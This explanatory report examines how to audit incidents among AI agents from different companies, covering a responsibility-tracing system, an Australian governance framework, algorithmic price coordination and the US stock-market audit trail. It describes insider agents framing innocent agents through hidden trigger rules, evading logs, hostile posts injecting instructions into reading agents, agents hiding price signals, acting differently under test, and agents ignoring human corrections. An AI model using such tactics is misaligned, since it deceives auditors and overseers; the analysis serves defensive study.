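The correct degrees in both experiments come from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. Du and Chen wrote separate code to calculate them for the factory, and this check exposed a bug in which an early production gate discarded all halt orders, including some whose bad timing had caused harm. An error of zero is therefore good evidence that the software implements the theory correctly. The experiments don't compare Audita's verdicts with human ones, so they don't show whether an experienced accident investigator would agree with the theory.

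This also affects the comparisons. Without its duties, Audita scored 0.408 on the maths problems, the same as the test that changes one step at a time. Its advantage over that test therefore comes entirely from applying the duties that also define the right answer. A correctly calculated Shapley share counts as an error whenever it differs from the degree of responsibility, as it does for A, B and C. The judges had to name one culprit, so even perfect reasoning would not have let them describe a shared cause correctly. The results show that this format is unsuitable, but they don't measure how well a language model would do if it could grade every participant.

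Even on these terms, Audita was not always more accurate than Shapley shares. With Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, Audita's error was 0.111, compared with 0.041 for Shapley shares. Audita's error was lower by 0.037 with Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.053 with Qwen2.5-72B. Du and Chen conclude that Audita's advantage grows with model capability, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the Llama result comes from only 25 incidents.

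Audita had to work without replay or signatures on the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun. It named the right agent in 41% of cases, compared with 41 to 51% for judges that used the same model. Any advantage it has depends on evidence that ordinary logs don't contain.

The accident records also support the design less than a reader might expect from 42 cases. None describes an accident with two causes that were each sufficient to produce it, the situation where Audita's half-and-half verdict is most distinctive. Du and Chen took that situation from legal and philosophical writing. Only one record involves a chain of delegated orders, though Du and Chen reasonably argue that such chains will be more common among AI agents than among older robots.

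A participant can lower its degree by sending the same order twice, a weakness in the formula that the tests don't cover. Du and Chen do prove that a participant can't lower its degree by splitting one order into several parts that work only together. But suppose A is the only planner and sends the same dangerous order twice, both copies take effect, and either would have been enough. X* then contains two messages, so A's degree falls from 1 to 1/2, although A has behaved no better. Shapley shares avoid this problem if the auditor treats each company, rather than each message, as a member of the group.

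The search is slow for large accidents because the time it takes roughly doubles with each message that might be a cause. It took 0.92 seconds with eight such messages and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, it would take more than an hour with 20 messages and about seven weeks with 30.

### Whoever writes the duties shapes the verdict

Du and Chen also changed only the standard of duty, keeping the causes of each incident the same, and the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict must include the standard used. That is sensible, but the result also shows how much power the people who write the list of duties have.

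In the medicine chain, each of the three agents has a degree of 1, and which company is in breach depends on the register, much as it depended on the contracts. If the register contains no duty to complete the allergy field or to ask about a blank one, Audita may report that all three companies helped cause the harm and that none of them did anything wrong. The prescribing agent's failure to ask would not appear as an omission, because Audita recognises an omission only when there was a registered duty to act.

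Three companies negotiating such a register would each have a reason to assign the duty to check to one of the others. Audita can consistently apply whatever they agree on, but it cannot determine whether the agreement was fair.

### Framing an innocent participant

Audita excludes forged messages from evidence because they fail the signature check. In Du and Chen's tests, the same forgeries caused an analysis of unsigned records to blame an innocent participant in all 450 attempts.

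A dishonest insider can make another agent look responsible without forging anything. Suppose agent V regularly sends a harmless message about its route, and agent M secretly follows a rule to send a dangerous order citing that message whenever it arrives, and to behave normally otherwise. Every signature is genuine, and the replay correctly shows that the accident would not have happened if V had stayed silent, so V gets a degree of responsibility of 1.

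A second method of framing is harder to spot. Suppose another agent is driving V's vehicle too fast, and M is due to send a second vehicle down the same corridor that would hit the worker anyway. If M cancels its vehicle, the collision depends on V's proper choice of route, and V's degree rises from 0 to 1. An ordinary search for causes would overlook the cancellation, because it did not cause the collision and isn't on the path from V's message to the harm.

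Du and Chen conclude that no record, however secure, can prevent an insider from turning an innocent participant into a cause. They prove that Audita will never find a participant culpable if that participant followed all its registered duties. The proof is simple. Culpability requires a breach, and Audita looks for one only in the participant's own messages and omissions, judged against what the participant had received, so accusations by others don't count. In 600 simulated attacks, V's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found V culpable.

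They also prove that Audita can expose the framing if each participant has a declared standard of normal behaviour. The auditor replaces M's actual conduct with the declared conduct and checks whether V's degree falls. If it does, Audita issues a certificate that identifies M's departure from the standard and that others can check by replay. The certificate doesn't prove bad intentions, since an agent may have a good reason to cancel a journey. Audita treats the framing as culpable only if M's departure also broke a registered duty.

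The protection has a gap, however, because the formal definition makes a participant culpable if it committed any breach and has a degree above zero, even if the breach did not cause the harm. If V had missed a required status report on the same day, M could use its hidden rule to make V a cause, and V would meet both conditions. Negligence law, by contrast, would require the injured person to show that the missed report led to the injury.

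### What a record cannot settle

Deleting evidence makes Audita's verdict less precise. If someone removes B's order from the sealed record of the factory accident, Audita can no longer determine whether A's order was the only one. It therefore reports A's degree as a range from 1/2 to 1 and B's as a range from 0 to 1/2, and it reports that a message by B is missing. Du and Chen prove that deletion can never clear a guilty participant, because the top of that participant's range stays at least as high as its original degree. The guarantee doesn't cover messages that a dishonest recorder drops before sealing the block.

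Another limit is that, as long as honest mistakes are possible, no auditor working only from records, even a human one, can both clear every agent that followed the rules and hold responsible every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. If the prescribing agent follows all its registered rules but still chooses the wrong medicine and harms the patient, the auditor has to give up one of these aims.

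Du and Chen give up the second aim, as negligence law does. They also show that, for many tasks, an auditor who achieved both aims could tell right answers from wrong ones, and so would have solved the original task. In the medicine chain, this means an audit needs both the logs and someone who knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

### What the companies would have to share

Audita's guarantees depend on three conditions, and each is harder to meet when the agents belong to different companies.

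The auditor must be able to replay the agents exactly. If someone else hosts the model, the auditor can only compare repeated runs statistically. At a 5% risk of error and with 100 replays of each version, the formula that Du and Chen use would require the observed fall in risk to exceed the preset margin by about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 replays of each, it would still have to exceed the margin by about 9 points, so the audit could miss a modest but real cause.

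Audita requires all communication between the agents to pass through the shared record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of it outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility (0.157 on their scale) but did not shift any onto the wrong participant. A phone call between two employees or a change to a database that two agents read would have the same effect.

Finally, the guarantee against convicting the innocent holds only if nobody steals a signing key. Audita treats a valid signature as proof of who acted, so a thief could commit a breach in another company's name.

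Du and Chen have tested all of this only in software, not yet on physical robots or in a working business. A factory owner could require every vendor to use the shared record and supply a replayable copy of its agent as a condition of sale. The clinic, the prescriber and the pharmacy have no common customer with that bargaining power. They might agree to share encrypted messages, since Audita needs only the hashes to seal the record, but a replay would require the unencrypted messages and the software that acted on them.

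## Australia's framework for AI agents from different organisations

When no common customer can require companies to keep a shared record, an auditor's options depend on which rules the companies share. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, organised their study for the Australian government around this point. They published it in August 2026 with funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The study offers companies, policymakers and researchers a way to analyse risks. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

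### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues classify systems by the minimum governance that binds any two agents in an interaction.

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims.
- Federated governance: several organisations deploy agents under common rules. They may negotiate the rules among themselves, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them.
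- Open environments: agents deal with strangers on the public internet and nobody governs the whole, although some participants may volunteer to follow the same standards.

A company can enter a harder tier by accident. If it builds a help desk for people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern. The medicine chain belongs to the federated tier if the three companies have agreed common rules, and is closer to an open environment if each accepts messages from the others without such rules.

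The tier determines the powers of an auditor who works for one of the companies:

| Tier | What the auditor can see | Whom the auditor can compel | What the auditor can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, provided the company logs them | Every team in the company | Any agent or workflow, and any action that is not yet final |
| Federated | The company's own records, and whatever the rules oblige others to share | Other participants, within the terms they accepted | The company's own agents; the platform's operator may be able to suspend others |
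| Open | The company's own records, and whatever others volunteer | Nobody outside the company | The company's own agents |

Under singular governance, the main limit is human attention. Agents can produce more activity than people can review, and tired reviewers start to approve whatever they are shown. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

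Seeing a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In mid-2025, an agent in AI Village, a public experiment with agents that share a chat and a file system, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

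In the federated tier, an auditor may fully understand a mistake but be unable to reverse it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can find the cause of the error in its own records, but it can't cancel the order without the seller or the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would have given it time to withdraw, but only the marketplace could impose one.

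In open environments, agents have no reliable way to recognise each other. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so one that cheats can return under another name. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A company can cap what its own agents spend and how fast they act, but no operator can halt a failure that is spreading through services many organisations share. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

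### When nobody can join the records

Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for an incident in which agents from different organisations interacted and nobody can connect the agents' records across those organisations. They propose a common identity system that links every agent to a responsible person or organisation. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents' actions. A shared log would connect those records, and participants could detect later changes to the log.

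No company can do this alone. The participants would have to require logging and signing in their agreement, and the marketplace, or a body they fund together, would have to run the identity system and the log.

Reid and colleagues call the problem "now addressable". That is fair for a marketplace that can turn away companies that refuse to comply, but optimistic for companies that buy their agents from different vendors. Those vendors may adopt incompatible standards, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting them. The IETF's refusal in July 2026 to form a working group on tracing delegation is another reason for doubt.

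Joined records would show the blank allergy field leaving one company and arriving at the next, but not what the blank meant. To address this, Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement define important terms and that the software carrying the messages enforce a common format. If that format allowed "none", "unknown" or the name of a medicine, but never a blank, the diagnostic agent could not have sent the form. This would take far less work than reconstructing the accident afterwards, although the companies would have to foresee which field mattered.

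The analysis also assumes that the people in charge keep to the agreement. Reid and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which those people break it, so the framework doesn't cover a company that secretly switches off its logging. An auditor can't assume compliance, because such a company may have the most to hide.

### Three sellers who all raise their prices

Some dangers are visible only in patterns across organisations, while each company's own records look normal. Reid and colleagues call the inability to see such patterns the population-scale monitoring gap. To close it, participants would have to agree to report incidents to one another, and someone would have to build a system that combines their data and monitors the whole population of agents.

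Price coordination shows how such a system could work. Suppose sellers A, B and C offer the same kettle on an online marketplace, and each lets its own agent set the price. Over the past year, each agent has changed its price by no more than €2 a week and raised it by €1 or more in one week out of five. Each seller has an alarm for weekly changes above €2. The wholesale price starts at €30.

| Week | A's price | B's price | C's price | Average margin if the wholesale price stays at €30 | Average margin if it rises to €31, €33 and €34 |
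|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €40 | €40 | €40 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 1 | €42 | €41 | €41 | €11.33 | €10.33 |
| 2 | €43 | €43 | €42 | €12.67 | €9.67 |
| 3 | €44 | €44 | €44 | €14.00 | €10.00 |

No seller's alarm goes off, because no price rises by more than €2 in a week, but the marketplace can compare all three. If the agents acted independently, the chance that they would all raise their prices by at least €1 in the same week would be 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125, which is about once every two and a half years. If each week were also independent of the last, the chance of three such weeks in a row would be about 1 in 2 million.

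This is a good reason to investigate, but the calculation rules out only coincidence. The agents may have coordinated, or they may all have reacted to the same event. If the wholesale price rose by €4 over the three weeks, three honest sellers who passed the increase on would have set exactly the same prices.

### What separates coordination from a rise in costs

The obvious check is the margins in the table, which rise by 40% if the wholesale price stayed the same but end at their starting level if it went up. However, the marketplace can see the sellers' prices but usually not what each seller paid, so it would need a published wholesale price or the sellers' invoices to calculate the margins.

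Another comparison is with sellers who face the same costs but no competition. If the only shop selling the kettle in its area also raises its price by €4, higher costs become the more likely explanation. If that shop's price stays the same, the way A, B and C compete has probably changed.

An investigator can also look at what happens after a price cut. Suppose each seller sells 100 kettles a week at €44 and makes a profit of €1,400. If seller A cuts its price to €42 and sells 150 kettles in the week before the others react, it makes €1,800, a gain of €400. Once the others match the cut, A sells 100 kettles a week again and makes only €1,200, which is €200 less than before the cut. If they match it after a day, A's initial gain shrinks to about €57. An agent that learns this will stop cutting its price. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the same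 mechanism, in which a seller gains less from a price cut the faster its rivals detect and respond to it.

But a seller who matches a price cut may simply be competing. Matching becomes suspicious when margins are high, every seller follows a cut at once and none is willing to undercut the others.

Even then, high margins don't prove coordination. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* presents a theoretical model in which prices rise because some firms can change them more often than others, or can commit to an automatic response. If one firm adopts the better technology, all firms can charge higher prices without using the usual cartel strategies.

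The agents' records may help answer the question. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that discuss prices openly, those that hide signals in their wording or bids, and those that arrive at high prices just by watching one another. Open discussion would show up in their messages. For agents that only watch one another, an auditor would have to examine the reasoning they write down before acting. An entry such as "rivals will match any cut, so keep the price high" would be strong evidence, but the lack of one would prove little, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its decision.

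Competing sellers may also be coordinating through a shared pricing service if they send it private data and accept the prices it recommends. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), American cases establish that sharing sensitive pricing information through a common intermediary can break competition law, particularly if the information is detailed, non-public or about future prices. Plaintiffs have brought such cases over rents, hotel rooms and health insurance payments.

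### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Most of these kinds of evidence appear in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a study of German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018, when pricing software that learns from data became widely available. The software was older than today's agents and did not use language models. German stations must report every price change to a public database in real time, so the researchers had the prices of every station in the country.

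The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that a head office's decision doesn't depend on one local manager.

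| Local market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 9% (0.8 cents per litre) |
| One station, no competitor in its postcode | No statistically significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up about 38% (3.2 cents per litre) |

The increase appeared where both rivals used the software, which suggests that the software weakened competition between them. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, but the highest prices at those stations fell.

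The timing is also consistent with learning. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. By then, stations were more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rise. The more expensive of the two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised their method. The version that Clark and Ershov, two of the four researchers, summarised in 2023 used four signs of adoption and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. Margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted. Reid and colleagues cite a figure of about 36%. Despite these differences, the published version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again found that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

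The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but weaker evidence that the stations' software learned to coordinate. The researchers inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, and knew of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. They also couldn't tell whether rival stations had bought the same software, which could have let one supplier observe both. Reid and colleagues can cite only simulations as evidence of price coordination by language-model agents.

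An auditor would struggle to repeat the study on an ordinary marketplace because it needed three years of prices from every seller, known wholesale prices, and hundreds or thousands of local markets to compare. Publishing prices also involves a trade-off. Germany created the public price database in 2013 partly because its authorities were worried about unspoken coordination, but Clark and Ershov point out that the database also lets pricing software watch every rival perfectly.

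### Acting on an alarm

In Reid and colleagues' pricing example, the marketplace's monitor detects matching price rises and automatically suspends the agents involved. The example doesn't consider whether costs have risen. In the honest version of the kettle example, this rule would suspend three sellers for passing on a wholesale price increase, and customers could no longer buy the kettle from any of them.

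Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct alarms. Suppose a marketplace monitors 10,000 products, and sellers coordinate on 50 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, so fewer than one in five would be right. If a check of wholesale prices removed 90% of the false alarms, about 20 would remain, and roughly two in three alarms would be right. An alarm would then be reliable enough to justify an inquiry, but not to justify suspending a business without one.

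For shared resources such as water or computing credits, Reid and colleagues recommend a graduated response that starts by slowing the agents down and ends with a general pause. A similar approach would work better for prices than automatic suspension. The marketplace could limit further increases for a few days while it asks the sellers for their invoices. Speed matters more when agents' reactions amplify one another, as in the stock market crash of 2010, because waiting for an inquiry may do more harm than acting on a false alarm.

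Sellers profit from coordination and so have little incentive to look for it, which is why Reid and colleagues argue that the shared rules must make monitoring compulsory. A marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale may also earn more when prices rise, so it may have little incentive to keep them low.

A competition authority has less of a conflict, but it may have no offence to pursue. According to Clark and Ershov, competition law in most countries applies to communication between competitors, so a company doesn't break it by deciding on its own to use pricing software, even if everyone pays a high price as a result. They suggest that authorities could instead identify pricing rules that make collusion more likely and require software to avoid them.

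To tell coordination from rising costs, the monitor would collect confidential prices and invoices from competitors, much like the common intermediaries in the American cases. It would have to keep this data from the sellers and their agents, who could otherwise use it to coordinate.

### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Unlike prices, which are easy to compare, an attack on many agents may look different in every company it reaches. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, whose posts can contain instructions aimed at whichever agent reads them. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours, or about seven an hour. Sixty were duplicate posts from a single actor. The figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

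Suppose agents from three companies read the same hostile post while researching a market. One follows an account it has no reason to follow. Another makes an unexpected request to an outside service. The third passes a strangely worded instruction to a colleague's agent. Each company might reasonably ignore the small oddity it sees. Somebody can detect the attack only by comparing the three incidents and finding that they began with the same post.

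That comparison requires a record of where each instruction came from. Reid and colleagues recommend tagging every piece of incoming data with its origin and passing the tag from agent to agent. On Moltbook this would not have been enough, because a security flaw allowed anyone to edit existing posts. An investigator who opened the post a week later might have found harmless text, so each company would also have to keep a copy of what its agent read.

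Counting agents can also mislead a monitor. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or nearly 90 agents per person. Fifty accounts that recommend the same tool may therefore reflect one person's opinion. An auditor who treats them as independent witnesses could overestimate the evidence, as could someone who relies on a majority vote among cars with identical detectors.

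Moltbook's operator could remove a hostile post, but could not inspect the agents that had already read it. Finding out what happened would depend on reports from the agents' owners, and no common rules require them to report. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain dramatic failures that were already public. Companies tend to keep smaller failures to themselves to protect their reputations, although a pooled record would help most with these.

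### Testing the agents together

Testing the companies' agents together might reveal some of these dangers before deployment. Each company can test its own agent against imitations of the others, but the result depends on how well it guesses what the others have built. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that shared rules require joint tests in a separate environment that resembles the real one. The operator would provide the environment, and every participant would have to enter its agent in the tests.

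In a joint test, testers can plant a fault and follow it through the system. In the medicine chain, they could send a fictional patient with a penicillin allergy through all three companies and delete the allergy at each handoff in turn. If the final output was still amoxicillin, the companies would learn that nobody checks a blank allergy field, without harming a real patient. For the kettle sellers, the testers could raise every seller's costs, have one seller cut its price, and see how the agents respond. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities run such simulations to find software that punishes price cuts to keep prices high.

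Passing the test wouldn't rule out the danger. The German margins took about a year to rise, so the software could have passed a test that covered a few weeks of trading. Language-model agents don't respond identically each time, so testers need many repetitions, and the number of possible situations grows quickly with each additional agent. An agent may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Competitors also have reason to be cautious because Reid and colleagues want participants to share the results, and a detailed report on how each rival's agent sets prices would be valuable to all of them.

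### How much the framework rests on

Reid and colleagues say they cover only a selection of risks and controls, and they leave each company to decide which controls are worth the cost. Their account of current practice is based on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, for which they thank ten people. The consultations suggested that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately in mid-2026. Most agents helped employees inside one company, and those that dealt with the public had narrow tasks.

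As a result, the framework is best supported for single companies and becomes more speculative in the other tiers. Several of its examples of federated governance still have people on one side, such as Walmart's purchasing agents, which negotiate with human suppliers. Many of its examples of failures between organisations come from simulations or from older technology such as the petrol-station software. Reid and colleagues defend starting early by arguing that shared monitoring will be cheaper to build now than to add once many agents depend on systems without it. That is plausible, but starting early also means that nobody has yet tried most of the federated remedies at scale.

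The framework is clearer about who could act than about who will. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to general-purpose AI developers and public bodies. Although they were judging AI risks in general, their answer raises a difficulty for federated governance, which relies heavily on the companies that use agents and the platforms where those agents interact.

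For risks that arise within one agent, Reid and colleagues refer companies to other guidance, including a framework for agents that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026. The authority also convened lawyers and technologists to examine liability, and they published a discussion paper in May. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, an executive at Singapore's government technology agency gives the example of an assistant that breaks into a server to book a class for its user and leaks other people's data. He points out that the people whose data leaked will never see the logs and software they need to prove what caused the leak. A federated log would contain some of that evidence, but only participants can access it under its rules, so an injured outsider would still need a court or regulator to open it.

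## The audit trail of the United States stock market

In the American stock market, a regulator can already open such records. Every exchange and broker must report its orders in shares and listed options to one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can search without asking each firm for its logs. Most of the systems behind these orders are trading programs that follow set rules or statistical models, not agents built on language models. But the systems belong to competing firms, and each firm's log shows only its own part of what happened, as in the medicine chain.

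The SEC proposed the database on 26 May 2010, 20 days after a crash that no single firm's records could explain.

### How trading programs interacted on 6 May 2010

Within 20 minutes that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell by about 700 points and then rebounded, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010). The SEC investigated together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff concluded that a single automated sale worth $4.1 billion had triggered the fall. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes this sequence:

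1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
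3. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster.
4. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to recover.
5. Many programs that traded individual shares had meanwhile stopped because prices were moving so sharply. With few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

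Step 3 was dangerous because the program treated volume as a sign of demand. If investors trade 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders also pass another 100,000 contracts among themselves in that first minute, the program sells 18,000, although no new investor wants to buy.

An auditor who read only the mutual fund's log would have seen a program keeping to its 9% target, and one who read only a high-frequency trader's log would have seen a firm reselling quickly to limit its risk. An auditor could see the feedback between them only in the combined records.

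The agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). On 24 May, their staff had still not identified the exact causes, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting of joint Advisory Committee* (2010). CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the final report's date as 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

Analysis and writing took up part of those five months, but joining the records was itself slow. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC explains that the older sources used different formats and often lacked a common identifier. "Blue sheets", the standard requests for data from brokers, covered only completed trades, not orders that brokers had changed, forwarded or cancelled.

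Even the time of an event was uncertain. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities reached the public feed at least 5 to 20 seconds late, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). Two firms using different feeds could therefore have honestly recorded different prices for the same share at the same moment.

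### Why the records did not produce one culprit

In April 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC brought charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand, and alleged that his large sell orders on 6 May 2010 had contributed to the crash. The staff report had blamed a different seller and did not mention him.

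Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that the crash would have been avoided without him.

Researchers with access to detailed records have also disagreed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the whole E-mini order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash and found the agencies' explanation consistent with the data.

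*The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

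These accounts are partly compatible, because under the NESS condition the selling program, the reselling and the loss of arbitrage could all be causes of the same crash. The researchers disagree about which of them were necessary for the crash. Nobody can settle this by replaying it, because an investigator would need a copy of every firm's program and would have to guess how human traders would have reacted if events that afternoon had gone slightly differently.

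More complete records did improve the debate. Blue sheets omit cancelled orders, so they could not have revealed spoofing, and Aldrich and colleagues could not have tested the accusation against Sarao from completed trades alone.

### Following one order between firms

The SEC adopted Rule 613, which requires the database, in July 2012 and approved the industry's detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the CAT was fully in place, 14 years after the crash. Enforcement settlements in 1996 and 2000 had required two earlier, narrower audit trails, one for shares listed on Nasdaq and one for options.

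The exchanges own the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. The exchanges and brokers report each time they create, receive, forward, change, cancel or execute an order.

Suppose Ana asks broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A forwards the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. In this simplified version of their reports, the identifiers and times are invented:

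| Reporter | Event | Recorded time | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives Ana's order | 10:00:00.130 | A-51 and a code for Ana's account |
| Broker A | Sends the order to B | 10:00:00.140 | A-51, sent as R-7 |
| Broker B | Receives the order from A | 10:00:00.095 | R-7, now B-88 |
| Broker B | Sends the order to the exchange | 10:00:00.105 | B-88, sent as R-9 |
| Exchange | Receives the order from B | 10:00:00.128 | R-9, now X-3 |
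| Exchange | Executes the order | 10:00:00.129 | X-3 |

Each firm numbers orders in its own way, but the sender and receiver both report the number under which the order passed between them. The CAT matches R-7 in A's report with R-7 in B's, then does the same with R-9. It links the six events in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives them all one order identifier.

The times in the table alone would be misleading. They place the exchange's execution of the order a millisecond before Ana placed it, because A's clock runs 30 milliseconds fast and B's runs 20 milliseconds slow. Both clocks are within the rules, which require brokers to keep the clocks for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of the official time from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds.

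Reports from both sides also make a broken handoff visible. If B mistakenly reports R-1 instead of R-7, the records will show an order sent by A with no matching receipt, and a receipt by B with no matching order. The operator's compliance statistics count such errors separately for senders and receivers, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). In the medicine chain, nobody recorded the handoff between the diagnostic and prescribing agents in this way.

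Trading firms have asked the SEC to drop some of this duplication. They argue that brokers need not report sending orders to an exchange, because the exchange already reports receiving them. Dropping the brokers' reports would save money, but regulators could no longer use them to detect a wrong or missing report from the exchange.

Broker A reports Ana's account under its own code, and the CAT links that code to a separate customer number that is the same at every broker. Regulators can then detect someone who buys through one broker and sells through another to make a share look popular. Under the design the SEC allowed in 2020, a broker runs the customer's social security number through a one-way calculation and sends only the result, which the CAT converts into the customer number.

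Brokers and exchanges must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and the CAT reports basic errors back to them by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until the third day to make corrections, and the linked and corrected data are due on the sixth.

This is a great improvement on 2010, but the CAT would not contain the trade that the agencies blamed for the crash, because it covers shares and listed options, and the mutual fund sold futures, which the CFTC oversees. To see how the crash began, investigators would have to combine the CAT's records with those of the futures exchange. Data that arrive the next day also could not have stopped the fall, whereas the exchange's automatic pause helped to stop it within seconds.

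### Ten times the expected volume

The 2016 plan anticipated 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC, up from 109 trillion in 2022. Options are one reason for the growth, because market-making programs constantly revise their quotes. The median number of daily options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

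Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million events. The total budget is easier to object to:

| Budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's estimate in 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | Over $248 million |
| Revised budget for 2025, November | About $188 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

The 2026 budget is a large saving but still almost three times the original estimate. These figures exclude what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports.

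In June 2026, brokers' reports had an error rate of 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options, according to the July issue of CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026). The rate is compliance errors divided by records processed. It varies from month to month. In March, it was 0.4606% for shares and 0.1420% for options, according to the April issue.

Even a low error rate matters when an auditor needs every report in a chain. Brokers A and B made four of the reports on Ana's order. If each had an independent 0.1789% chance of an error, about one such order in 140 would have at least one faulty broker report. In practice errors tend to cluster, since one badly configured program can spoil thousands of reports at once. The rate also covers only the errors that the checks can find. If a broker invents an order and reports it in the right format, the report may well pass the checks.

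### Privacy and security

Some of the strongest objections to the CAT concern how much it lets the government see about ordinary investors. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argues that the CAT's collection of personal information violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The plaintiffs in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a lawsuit in Texas, dispute the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep that case on hold until 15 July.

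The SEC has responded mainly by removing personal data in stages:

| Date | What the SEC allowed the CAT to drop |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of American individuals |
| January 2026 | Those details for foreign individuals, companies and authorised traders; employers' identification numbers; customer data already stored |

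The January 2026 order also made the two earlier exemptions permanent. FINRA's chief executive had called for the CAT to stop collecting retail investors' personal information, although FINRA considers its security controls extensive.

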